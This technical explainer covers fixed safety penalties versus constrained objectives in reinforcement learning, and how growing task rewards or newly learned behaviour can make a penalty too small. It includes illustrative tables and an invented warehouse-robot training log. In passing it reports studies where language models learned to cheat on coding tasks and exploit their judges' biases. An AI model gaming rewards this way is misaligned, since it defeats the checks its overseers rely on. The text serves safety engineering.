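# Fixed safety penalties and growing task rewards in reinforcement learning

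## What a fixed penalty weight does and how training can outgrow it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing its task. It picks its actions using a policy, which is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt at the task, called an episode, and training adjusts the policy to increase the average return. Engineers use reinforcement learning to teach robots to walk and to improve the answers of language models.

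When a reward measures only the task, more training does not teach the agent to be safe. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes experiments with language models in small grid worlds where a hidden score tracked safety. Training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward, but it did not improve the safety score and sometimes lowered it. Designers therefore often measure unsafe behaviour separately and penalize the agent for it.

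### The penalised objective and the constrained problem

In a driving task, the cost might be 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses a penalty weight, written λ, and trains the agent to maximise

J_R(π) − λ J_C(π),

where π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected task return and J_C(π) is its expected total cost over an episode. A fixed weight keeps the same value from the first training step to the last. Because everything ends up in one number, ordinary training software can maximise it without modification. The price of this convenience, according to the analysis in *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safe control of complex systems, is that safety and performance compete inside a single optimisation, so that a step towards safety can undo progress on the task.

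A useful penalty weight lies somewhere between the extremes of no penalty and no task reward. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only on task outcomes solved their tasks but broke many rules. When agents received a penalty but no task reward, task success fell to zero in every repetition of the experiment, because an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing.

There is another way to state what the designer wants, which is to name the acceptable outcome and leave the price open. The designer sets a cost limit d, and the problem becomes

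maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

This is the constrained problem, which *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed as the standard way to express safety requirements in the field. One reason it gives is that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit d marks that point. The penalised objective has no such point and subtracts λ for each unit of cost, whether the policy is far above the limit or well below it. The limit is also in collisions per episode, which an engineer or a regulator can discuss, whereas the weight is in units of reward per collision.

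A penalty weight is too low when some policy that exceeds the cost limit scores higher on the penalised objective than every policy that stays within the limit. Training then pushes the agent towards the unsafe policy, and more effective training makes the agent more likely to reach it.

### The car and the fine

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a suite of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, the car can earn more overall by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under the constrained formulation, the designer would instead pick an acceptable collision rate, and the fine would rise until the car met it.

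OpenAI gave no figures, so those in the table below are illustrative. The car can drive carefully or recklessly, and reckless driving always causes two collisions per episode. The fine is 3 in every row, and the cost limit is zero collisions. Pay is 1 per trip except in the last row, where it is 3.

| Situation | Careful driving | Reckless driving | Extra pay per collision | Does the fine of 3 suffice? |
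|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 trips, score 10 | 14 trips, score 14 − 6 = 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Reckless driving improves most | 12 trips, score 12 | 22 trips, score 22 − 6 = 16 | 5 | No |
| Both styles gain 10 trips | 20 trips, score 20 | 24 trips, score 24 − 6 = 18 | 2 | Yes |
| Pay triples | 10 trips, score 30 | 14 trips, score 42 − 6 = 36 | 6 | No |

The fourth column shows the exchange rate, the extra task return the car can gain for each extra collision. The fine deters reckless driving only if it is larger than this rate. At the starting point, driving recklessly adds four trips and two collisions, a rate of 2, so a fine of 3 is large enough. Once the car learns to make 22 reckless trips but only 12 careful ones, the rate rises to 5 and the same fine is too small.

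A larger return does not by itself weaken the fine. In the third row, the return from careful driving has doubled, but the fine works as well as before because the gap between the two styles is still four trips. A designer would need the collision count to distinguish this harmless case from the harmful one, because the number of trips roughly doubles in both, from 10 to 20 here and from 10 to 22 there. Learning does not always weaken a penalty, either. If the car learnt to make 14 trips carefully while reckless driving stayed at 14, collisions would gain it no extra trips, and any positive fine would be enough.

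A very large penalty offers less protection than it seems to. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) warns that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere or if the penalty is on the wrong scale. Bista adds that the agent acts on its own estimates of future reward, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, so it may collide even when avoiding the collision would truly score higher.

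### Three causes of an insufficient weight

Tripling the task reward changes only its scale, and the car has learnt nothing new. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives the general rule. If all the rewards in a constrained problem are multiplied by a constant ρ, the best policy stays the same, but the weight that produces it must also be multiplied by ρ. A fine of 9 would therefore correct the last row of the table, where careful driving would win by 30 to 24. The scale of the cost matters too. In one experiment in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), the agent needed a larger weight to achieve similar results when the cost of falling into holes was lower.

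Few designers would triple a reward and forget the penalty, but their software may do something similar. Training programs commonly normalise rewards or returns, which means subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. *K-Score* (2026) identifies a weakness of the practice: the rewards change as the policy changes, so the running figures chase a moving target. Suppose that a program divides the task reward by its standard deviation σ and leaves the cost alone. This amounts to multiplying the penalty weight by σ. If the car's returns become more consistent and σ falls from 1 to one third, a fine of 3 acts like a fine of 1, although nobody has touched the setting. (If σ rises, the same mechanism makes the agent too cautious.)

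Normalising after the subtraction avoids this error, since reward and penalty then shrink together, but it introduces another. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025), a paper on shortening language models' answers, analyses the problem in GRPO, a training method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The penalty's effect then depends on how much the task outcomes vary among those answers. If all the answers succeed or all fail, the weight cancels out of the calculation.

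Rising reward-model scores are a separate cause, and one peculiar to tasks whose reward nobody can write down as a formula. To train a language model to give good answers, developers first train a second network, the reward model, on human or AI judgements of which answer in a pair is better. The usual training rule, which *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) sets out, minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

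where x is the prompt, r(x, y_w) and r(x, y_l) are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, and σ here stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores enters the rule. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the absolute level of a score carries no information. The size of a gap reflects how confidently the reward model separates two answers, which is not the same as how much harm a better answer would justify.

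Training is meant to raise the language model's scores, so they go up over time. As in the car example, the increases that matter are those that change the gap between the scores. Suppose, again for illustration, that a harmless answer scores 2, a harmful one scores 3, and the penalty subtracts 2 for the harm. After the penalty, the harmless answer leads by 2 to 1. If both scores rise by 4, it still leads, by 6 to 5. But if the harmless answer's score rises only to 4 while the harmful one's rises to 7, the harmful answer leads by 5 to 4 even after the penalty.

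Such a gap can open even if the model becomes no more helpful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models under stronger optimisation pressure move on to exploiting the biases of whatever judge scores them. A designer who set the weight by looking at early answers would not have seen how high later answers can score.

The remaining cause is newly learned unsafe behaviour, as in the second row of the table. The reward formula and its scale don't change, but the agent finds a way to break the rules that earns more reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe area. The robot roughly kept to its cost limit until about iteration 350 of training, when it learnt to run and its cost spiked. That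 run used an adaptive multiplier, a weight that an automatic rule raises when cost exceeds the limit. The rule could not raise the weight fast enough, and a fixed weight would not have risen at all.

How often this happens is less clear. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately gave one term too little weight in four simulated tasks. Larger networks earned less true reward in only one of them, a traffic task with too small a penalty on lane changes, but there the drop was abrupt. In the Atari game Riverraid, where the weight on smooth movement was too low, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training went on. An insufficient weight can thus go unnoticed for a long time, until the agent is able to exploit it.

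Recent work on language models has recorded similar delays, though for cheating on programming exercises rather than for a safety cost. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models tried to cheat during roughly the first 10 training steps and failed. They returned to solving problems honestly until about step 25, then began cheating successfully. The pattern held for both models in the study across five random seeds. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that the onset of cheating coincided with a plateau in true performance in two models and with a drop in others. A plateau would fit the explanation that the exchange rate drives the change, since honest work then stops bringing further gains in reward while cheating still does. However, the timing alone does not establish the cause, and a drop may simply result from the cheating.

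The causes need different fixes. A designer who knows that the reward has grown by some factor can multiply the penalty weight by the same factor, but nobody can do this for a behaviour the agent hasn't discovered yet.

### Two objections to a fixed trade-off

Ray and colleagues doubt that designers can count on the penalty weight being right even at the start of training. Their first objection is that designers cannot work out the correct weight from the safety requirement beforehand. "At most one collision per thousand trips" is a clear requirement, but it does not translate into a value of λ that the designer could check in advance. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything.

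The range between a penalty weight that is too low and one that is too high can be narrow. When Achiam and colleagues trained their four-legged robot with a fixed weight of 1, it earned high reward but committed massive safety violations. With a weight of 5, it never learnt to earn any reward. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes the same dilemma for a machine that has to reach a target among obstacles. Low collision penalties lead to reckless movement, and high ones discourage exploration.

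*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) extends the objection to deep learning in general. They argue that a penalty weight sets the trade-off between the task and the constraint, not the level the constraint reaches, so the designer has to find the right weight by trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In one of their examples, a network had to work without half of its connections, and the search took seven runs. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a weight that hits the target, so this is mainly an objection to how much training the search takes.

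In some problems, though, no amount of searching will find a suitable weight. Suppose that the designer of the car, at the starting point in the table, would tolerate an average of one collision per episode. The best permissible plan is to drive recklessly in half of the episodes, for an average of 12 trips and one collision. No fixed fine makes this plan score higher than every other plan. If the fine is below 2, the car scores highest by always driving recklessly, and if it is above 2, by always driving carefully. At exactly 2, every mixture scores the same, including those that exceed the limit. Ramirez and colleagues prove a related result for a small mathematical problem in which every weight leads either to a violation or to needless caution.

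They argue against using fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may be better for a preference with no clear threshold, and that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Fixed weights are also still in use. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on robot locomotion, lists fixed weights, which engineers tune beforehand, and adaptive weights as the two main ways to apply penalties.

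Ray and colleagues' second objection is that a penalty weight may fail to keep the agent safe during training, even if the best policy under that weight is safe. In the car example, a novice might complete two trips when it drives carefully, and nine trips with two collisions when it drives recklessly. With a fine of 3 per collision, reckless driving then scores 3 and careful driving scores 2, although the same fine would be enough to restrain the car at the table's starting point. Even a sufficient fine does not prevent the first collisions, because the car has to collide before it can learn about the fine.

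Experiments support this. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), the penalty for a violation was on the same scale as the task reward, −1 in a ball task and −1000 in a spaceship task. Agents trained with these penalties still accumulated violations, whereas agents with an added layer that corrected dangerous actions before they took effect accumulated none. Violations during training harm nobody in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, so they judge an agent partly by its average cost over the entire training run.

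They hold that constraints resolve both objections, provided that the training method also respects the constraints while the agent explores. This condition matters because setting a limit does not make an agent obey it from the first step. As Ray and colleagues recognise in their reply to critics, constraints also share a weakness with penalties, because the designer still has to define the cost. If the cost counts collisions with cars but not with bicycles, hitting a bicycle adds no penalty at any weight and violates no limit.

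## Working out how large the weight must be, and checking it during training

The penalty weight a task needs depends on how much extra return the agent could gain by exceeding the cost limit. A designer who knew this gain could easily calculate the weight. In practice, the designer has to estimate the gain by training many agents, or choose a weight large enough for the worst case. Either the estimate or the worst-case weight can become outdated as the agent learns, so the designer has to keep checking it.

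### The required weight is a slope

Let R*(d) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach with an expected cost of at most d. R* never decreases as d increases, because a looser limit rules out fewer policies. The slope of R* at a given limit is the exchange rate between return and cost there.

The required weight, λ*, equals this slope. To see why, suppose that a policy has cost d and return R*(d), so that it solves the constrained problem. Suppose also that some weight λ makes it the top scorer on the penalised objective. Then every policy π satisfies

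J_R(π) − λ J_C(π) ≤ R*(d) − λd.

Now let π be the best policy under a different limit, d′. Its return is R*(d′) and its cost is at most d′, so

R*(d′) ≤ R*(d) + λ(d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ that touches the curve at d, and the curve never rises above it. Where the curve is smooth, only the tangent satisfies both conditions, so λ must equal the curve's slope at d. Where the curve has a corner, any λ between the slopes on the two sides works. A weight below the slope just beyond the limit is too small, because an extra unit of cost then adds more reward than penalty. A weight above the slope just inside the limit makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

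Suppose that R*(d) = 100 + 20√d. The slope is 10/√d, so a limit of 100 needs a weight of 1, a limit of 25 needs a weight of 2, and a limit of 4 needs a weight of 5. Stricter limits need larger weights because the agent gives up its least profitable risks first.

If every task reward triples, the curve becomes 300 + 60√d and its slope triples everywhere, so at the limit of 25 the weight must rise from 2 to 6. If the designer leaves the weight at 2, the agent accepts more cost until the slope has fallen to 2, which happens at a cost of 225, nine times the limit. The scaling rule of Stooke and colleagues follows in the same way, because multiplying the reward by ρ multiplies the whole curve, and so its slope λ*, by ρ.

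Adding the same constant to every policy's return raises the curve without changing its slope, so λ* stays the same. A bonus for each step can change λ*, because it often adds more to some policies' returns than to others'. In walking tasks where a fall ends the episode, for example, an agent that stays upright collects the bonus for longer. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed such a bonus from their test tasks because it built the safety goal into the task reward.

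For a real task nobody has a formula for the curve, but a designer can trace it by training agents at many fixed weights and plotting their returns against their costs. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for eight simulated robot tasks, using 25 weights between 0.1 and 10 and ten training runs for each weight. In a task called Circle, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. In another, called Button, the slope was roughly constant. The best weight varied with the task and with the limit. (These weights are not in units of return per unit of cost, because the training program rescaled the cost term so that a weight of 1 gave reward and cost equal influence.)

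The sweep took 2,000 training runs, and agents trained with the resulting weights still missed their target costs fairly often. For each task, Spoor and colleagues used the curves to pick a weight for each of two cost limits, then trained ten agents with each weight. The average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases. In others it was far below, as in Circle, where agents with a limit of 25 averaged 4.75. The researchers attribute some of the error to the smoothing of the curves, and they found large differences between runs with the same weight.

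### Sudden switches between policies

A straight stretch of the curve is awkward for a fixed weight. Suppose the weight is 2 and a reckless policy incurs 20 more units of cost than a cautious one. After the penalty, the reckless policy's reward exceeds the cautious one's by 20 × (exchange rate − 2). It is 0.2 lower at an exchange rate of 1.99 and 0.2 higher at 2.01, so a change of about 1% in the exchange rate raises the cost of the best policy by 20. A long record of low cost before the exchange rate passed 2 would have been no sign of this jump.

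*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) works through a small case. An agent moves between a base and two sites, A and B. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. Since the requirements are minimums, the weights multiply a bonus for time at the sites instead of a penalty. While both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves less than the two thirds that the sites require. When the weight for A is above 1 and larger than the weight for B, the best policy is to stay at A for ever. When both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same score.

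The learned policy takes time to follow such a switch. In one of their experiments with automatically adjusted weights, the weight for A passed 1 after about 382,000 training episodes, but the policy did not change until about 390,000. An agent may likewise look safe for a while after its penalty has become too small.

### When a fixed weight solves the constrained problem

For a given weight, let

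g(λ) = max over π of [J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)].

This is the penalised objective with the constant λd added. A policy within the limit loses nothing from the second term, so g(λ) is never less than R*(d). The duality gap is the difference between the smallest value of g(λ) and R*(d). If the gap is zero, some weight λ makes g(λ) equal to R*(d), the best value of the constrained problem.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof relies on the fact that, for any two policies, a third exists whose return and cost both lie the same chosen fraction of the way between theirs. The curve R* therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, so at each limit inside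 its range, some line touches it from above. The slope of that line is λ*.

A zero gap means that the two problems have the same best value, but training with λ* may still produce a policy that breaks the constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that every solution of the constrained problem has the highest score at λ*, but policies that break the constraint may tie with it, as in the example of the two sites. If only one policy has the highest score at λ*, that policy solves the constrained problem.

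Ties are common because a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, while a problem with a constraint may have only random solutions, as for the car whose designer tolerates one collision per episode. In the example of the two sites, the solution is to choose between the two permitted moves with equal probability at every step, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place. Training with a single reward does not favor this policy over the others that tie with it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem by continuing to update the weights after training, so that the agent switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time.

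Neural networks add some error because they cannot represent every possible policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting gap by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor, the number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies ε by 100. They acknowledge that commonly used networks often output only the average of a bell-shaped distribution, and sometimes its width, so they may not be flexible enough for ε to be small.

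In a hopping task, Spoor and colleagues measured a curve that was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The true R* can't become steep again like this, because policies can be mixed, so the measured curve must reflect imperfect training, noise or smoothing.

### Penalties that suffice in the worst case

Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero, since no policy can have a cost below zero. Designers often want a limit of zero for events such as a fall or a crash. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) cover this case for systems without randomness. They prove that any penalty for failure at or above some finite size makes the best policy avoid failure wherever it can be avoided, and that this policy is still the best of the safe ones. They add that the smallest such penalty is often impossible to compute.

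Thomas and colleagues give a formula for a penalty that is large enough. In their setting, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step from then on. The penalty suffices if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards for a single step. H is the number of steps within which a violation must follow once it has become unavoidable. A car that is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but it will do so within H steps whatever the driver does.

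The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can collect at most r_max for H steps and then pays C for ever, which is worth at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and collect at least r_min per step, for a discounted total of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the first quantity to be smaller than the second and solving for C gives the bound.

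The table applies the bound with γ = 0.99. The last column divides C by 1 − γ, which converts a penalty repeated at every step forever into a single penalty of equal discounted value.

| Task reward per step | H | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 1.06 | 106 |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| −1 to 0 | 10 | 1.11 | 111 |
| 1 to 2 | 10 | −0.89 | None needed |

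In the first row, the agent can collect ten rewards of 1 before the violation, worth 9.56 after discounting. The penalty arrives ten steps later, so it counts for only 90% of its size and has to be 10.6. Multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the required penalty by ten. A longer delay before the violation also raises the required penalty, and the bound grows exponentially with H.

In the fourth row, the agent may lose up to 1 at every step while it stays safe, so without a large penalty it would have an incentive to crash and end these losses. In the last row, the agent earns at least 1 at every safe step, so the loss of future rewards is enough to deter it from crashing.

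Unlike a measured slope, the bound covers behaviour that the agent has not discovered yet, as long as no single step earns more than r_max. Thomas and colleagues' training program recalculates r_max and r_min from the observed rewards after every episode and updates C to match, so C can account for a higher reward only after the agent has received it. A reward model whose scores have no ceiling has no r_max, so a designer would have to cap the scores before using the bound.

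The designer must also be able to list the unsafe states and know H, or a number larger than H. The bound assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. Thomas and colleagues sketch a version for random outcomes, but it does not yet produce a usable penalty. Let p be the risk of a violation at which an action counts as unsafe, and let q be the lowest probability that a violation follows such an action within H steps. Their formula requires qγ^H to be larger than p, but their definitions imply that q is at most p, so no penalty can meet the requirement.

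Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance in a different way. They study tasks without discounting in which entering an unsafe state ends the episode. The reward for entering it must be lower than both r_min and

(r_min − r_max) × D/K.

D is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. K measures how much the agent's choices affect its probability of ending safely. It is 1 when chance plays no part and approaches 0 as outcomes come to depend entirely on chance. If rewards span a range of 1 and D is 20, the penalty must exceed 20 when K is 1 and 40 when K is 0.5. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present this threshold as exact, but it is safer to treat it as sufficient but not always necessary, since an agent whose safest route also earns the most reward needs no penalty.

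D and K are hard to measure, so the training program sets the penalty using the gap between the highest and lowest returns the agent has predicted so far. The penalty therefore grows as the agent predicts higher returns from the task. In tests on a simulated robot whose episodes ended at the first collision, the robot still collided often with a fixed penalty of 1, and two constrained training methods did little better. The growing penalty cut collisions sharply, though the robot also earned lower returns.

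### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

Massiani and colleagues see no theoretical objection to setting the penalty far above the safety threshold, because the best policy stays the same. But they warn that, in practice, an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava from 0 to 5 in a small grid world where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones lengthened training. When Thomas and colleagues set the penalty C by hand in their robot tasks, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in task reward. A designer who cares about accidents during training might accept the slower growth.

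Stooke and colleagues point out that a large weight can change the network's parameters so much in one update that learning becomes unstable. They divide the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep the updates at a steady size. With a weight of 1,000, however, this multiplies the task reward by only 1/1,001, so the agent has little incentive to learn the task. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) reports that large weights and large swings in the weight caused similar instability in actor-critic methods, which train one network to act and another to predict returns. The researchers therefore kept the weight within fixed bounds.

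Some tasks have few or no suitable fixed weights. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search over eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 for one that kept the return close to its level without a penalty. In a driving task called CarGoal, none of them did, so the researchers used the smallest, 0.3.

### What to record during training

The total reward is a poor guide to safety, because it rises whenever the task return grows faster than the penalty. The designer should plot the cost separately, next to the limit, using measurements from real episodes. Some training programs use a network's prediction of the cost instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), these predictions were biased enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, so the researchers switched to the actual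 cost of each training episode.

The average cost can be below the limit even when some runs exceed it. In one of Spoor and colleagues' tests, a running robot had a cost limit of 400. Its average cost across ten runs was 284, but the standard deviation was 428, so some runs must have been well over the limit.

A second useful quantity is the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would raise a quantity fastest, and its size is the rate of that increase. Training on the penalised objective follows the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient, so the task reward influences the update more than the penalty does when the ratio is larger than λ. When training has settled at a smooth optimum, the two terms cancel and the ratio equals λ. Stooke and colleagues use this ratio to rescale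 the penalty automatically, and they note that the balance can shift considerably within a single run.

A high ratio can be harmless, because an agent that rarely meets danger has little cost left to reduce and therefore a small cost gradient. A high ratio is more worrying when the cost is near or above the limit.

Training compares episodes, so the spread of each term across a batch of episodes shows how much it contributes to learning. If the standard deviation is 40 for the task return and 5 for the penalty, the task return largely determines which episodes the agent learns to repeat. A penalty that is the same in every episode teaches the agent nothing, because it only adds a constant to every return.

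All these measurements depend on how the designer defines cost. The designer therefore also needs safety tests that are not used in training. Ideally, these tests put the agent in unfamiliar situations and count harms that the cost leaves out. In the experiments on learning from pixels, the researchers did not use evaluation episodes to train the policy or adjust the weight. If test results fed back into training, the agent could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer elsewhere.

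### An invented training log

The figures in this log are invented. A warehouse robot earns reward for deliveries and incurs a cost of 1 each time it enters a walkway someone is using. The cost limit is 1 per episode and the penalty weight is 5. After every 100,000 training steps, the designer runs 50 safety tests in warehouse layouts the robot has never seen.

| Training steps | Task return | Cost | Total reward | Gradient ratio | Spread of return | Spread of penalty | Failed tests |
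|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 2.4 | 28 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 22 |
| 200,000 | 60 | 0.8 | 56 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 300,000 | 75 | 0.8 | 71 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 11 |
| 400,000 | 100 | 2.4 | 88 | 24 | 32 | 7 | 27 |
| 500,000 | 140 | 6.0 | 110 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 41 |

The total reward rises at every checkpoint, so a designer who watched only that would think the run was going well. The cost starts above the limit but is within it at 200,000 and 300,000 steps. By 300,000 steps, however, the gradient ratio has risen from 5 to 9, the task return varies much more than the penalty, and the number of failed tests has nearly doubled. The first two changes may just mean that the robot is learning faster routes that are still safe, but the increase in failed tests is a reason to stop and investigate.

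At 400,000 steps the cost is more than twice the limit. To estimate the exchange rate, the designer sorts the latest episodes by cost and compares the top and bottom thirds. The top third averaged 4 walkway entries and a return of 116, while the bottom third averaged 1 entry and a return of 89. The robot therefore gained 27 units of return for 3 extra entries, or 9 per entry, while the penalty was only 5 per entry. The same calculation gave 3 at 200,000 steps and 4.5 at 300,000, so the exchange rate passed the weight between 300,000 and 400,000 steps.

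This estimate is rough, because a busy layout might produce both more deliveries and more people in the walkways. To get a better estimate, the designer could continue training from the same checkpoint with two slightly different weights, then divide the difference in return between the two runs by the difference in cost. This is a small version of the sweep by Spoor and colleagues.

By 500,000 steps, nearly every episode includes about six entries. The penalty per episode is larger than ever, at about 30 points, but its spread is only 5. It therefore barely distinguishes one episode from another and has almost no influence on what the robot learns.

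The designer still has to find out why the exchange rate rose. One way is to save the episodes from 200,000 steps and rescore them with the current reward calculation. If their average return had gone from 60 to 180, the reward would have tripled in scale, and tripling the weight would correct it. Here the old episodes still score 60, so the robot has found a way to earn more reward by using the walkways. The designer could go back to the checkpoint at 300,000 steps, when the robot still kept to the limit, and resume with a weight well above 9. The exchange rate may keep rising after that, so the designer has to keep taking the same measurements.

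## What experiments with simulated robots and games show about fixed penalties

Experiments with fixed penalties have produced many unsafe agents, for two possible reasons. The penalty weight may never have suited the task, in which case a few more trials might have found a better one. Or the weight may have kept the cost within the limit early in training but stopped doing so as the agent improved. Researchers have shown repeatedly that results are sensitive to the weight, and that a value that works in one task can fail in another. They have much less evidence of drift within a single run.

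A designer can handle sensitivity by tuning the penalty weight before the final run. Tuning helps less with drift, because a weight that works in short trials may fail in a longer run.

In most of the experiments, researchers train a separate agent with each penalty weight and compare the agents at the end. These sweeps can show how sensitive the results are to the weight, but they can show drift only if the researchers also follow each agent through training. Even then, a rising cost is ambiguous. The exchange rate may have risen past the weight during training, or it may have exceeded the weight from the start while the cost climbed slowly towards the limit.

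### Sweeps over several tasks

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks set in the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the screen. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and incurs a cost for picking up harmful ones. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave and incurs a cost for injuries from falls. In the other tasks, it must deliver weapons without overloading itself (Armament Burden), collect items without standing on lava (Volcanic Venture), and shoot enemies (Collateral Damage) or detonate barrels (Detonator's Dilemma) without hurting bystanders. Each episode lasts a minute of game time.

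The researchers trained agents on the easiest version of each task with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the final cost per episode, with the task return in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 9.1 (16.4) | 1.6 (3.9) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 92.2 (128.6) | 19.1 (42.3) | 6.0 (25.9) | 2.1 (17.6) |
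| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 408.4 (609.7) | 399.1 (441.6) | 2.3 (196.9) | 1.2 (203.5) |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 50.5 (94.9) | 23.1 (57.0) | 6.0 (18.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 41.3 (109.6) | 33.2 (86.7) | 24.6 (64.8) | 8.6 (30.4) |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 13.3 (35.3) | 10.3 (27.9) | 6.4 (18.4) | 0.2 (0.6) |

No single penalty weight works in every game. A weight of 2 is too small for Collateral Damage, but with the same weight the agent earns almost no reward in Armament Burden, Remedy Rush and Detonator's Dilemma. In Armament Burden, even the smallest weight tested keeps the safety cost far below the limit.

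The outcome can change abruptly, as in Precipice Plunge, where lowering the penalty weight from 1 to 0.5 raises the cost from 2.3 to 399.1 and the return from 196.9 to 441.6. The extra return per unit of extra cost is 244.7/396.8, or about 0.62. This ratio lies between the two weights, so the jump is consistent with what one would expect from the penalised objective.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty can produce many different trade-offs after extensive tuning but cannot satisfy a given cost limit. Four weights are too few to support such a strong conclusion. In Remedy Rush, for example, some weight between 1 and 2 might bring the cost close to 5. With a weight of 0.1, the agents in Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge earned about two and a half times the return listed in the benchmark's main results for agents with no penalty. The two sets of figures are probably not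 comparable, so the sweep's returns are best judged only against each other.

The benchmark's main results show the same sensitivity across versions of a single task. With a weight of 1, agents in the easiest version of Remedy Rush earned a return of 28.2 at a cost of 6.8. The next version has fewer health items, more harmful ones and periods of darkness. With the same weight, agents in that version learnt to avoid nearly everything and earned a return of 0.01 at a cost of 0.03.

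This was a failure of learning, because much better play was possible under the same penalty. A human player earned 34.7 in that version at a cost of 1.2, or 33.5 after a penalty with a weight of 1, while the agents scored slightly below zero. Early in training, an agent that collects items clumsily loses more from harmful ones than it gains from healthy ones, and it may stop collecting items before it learns to tell the two kinds apart.

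A fixed weight can also work well by chance. Tomilin and colleagues chose the weight of 1 in their main experiments arbitrarily, but in the easiest version of Precipice Plunge and the middle version of Armament Burden, it produced the highest return of any method that stayed within the limit. The other methods tested included several that adjust the weight automatically.

### Older comparisons on simulated robots

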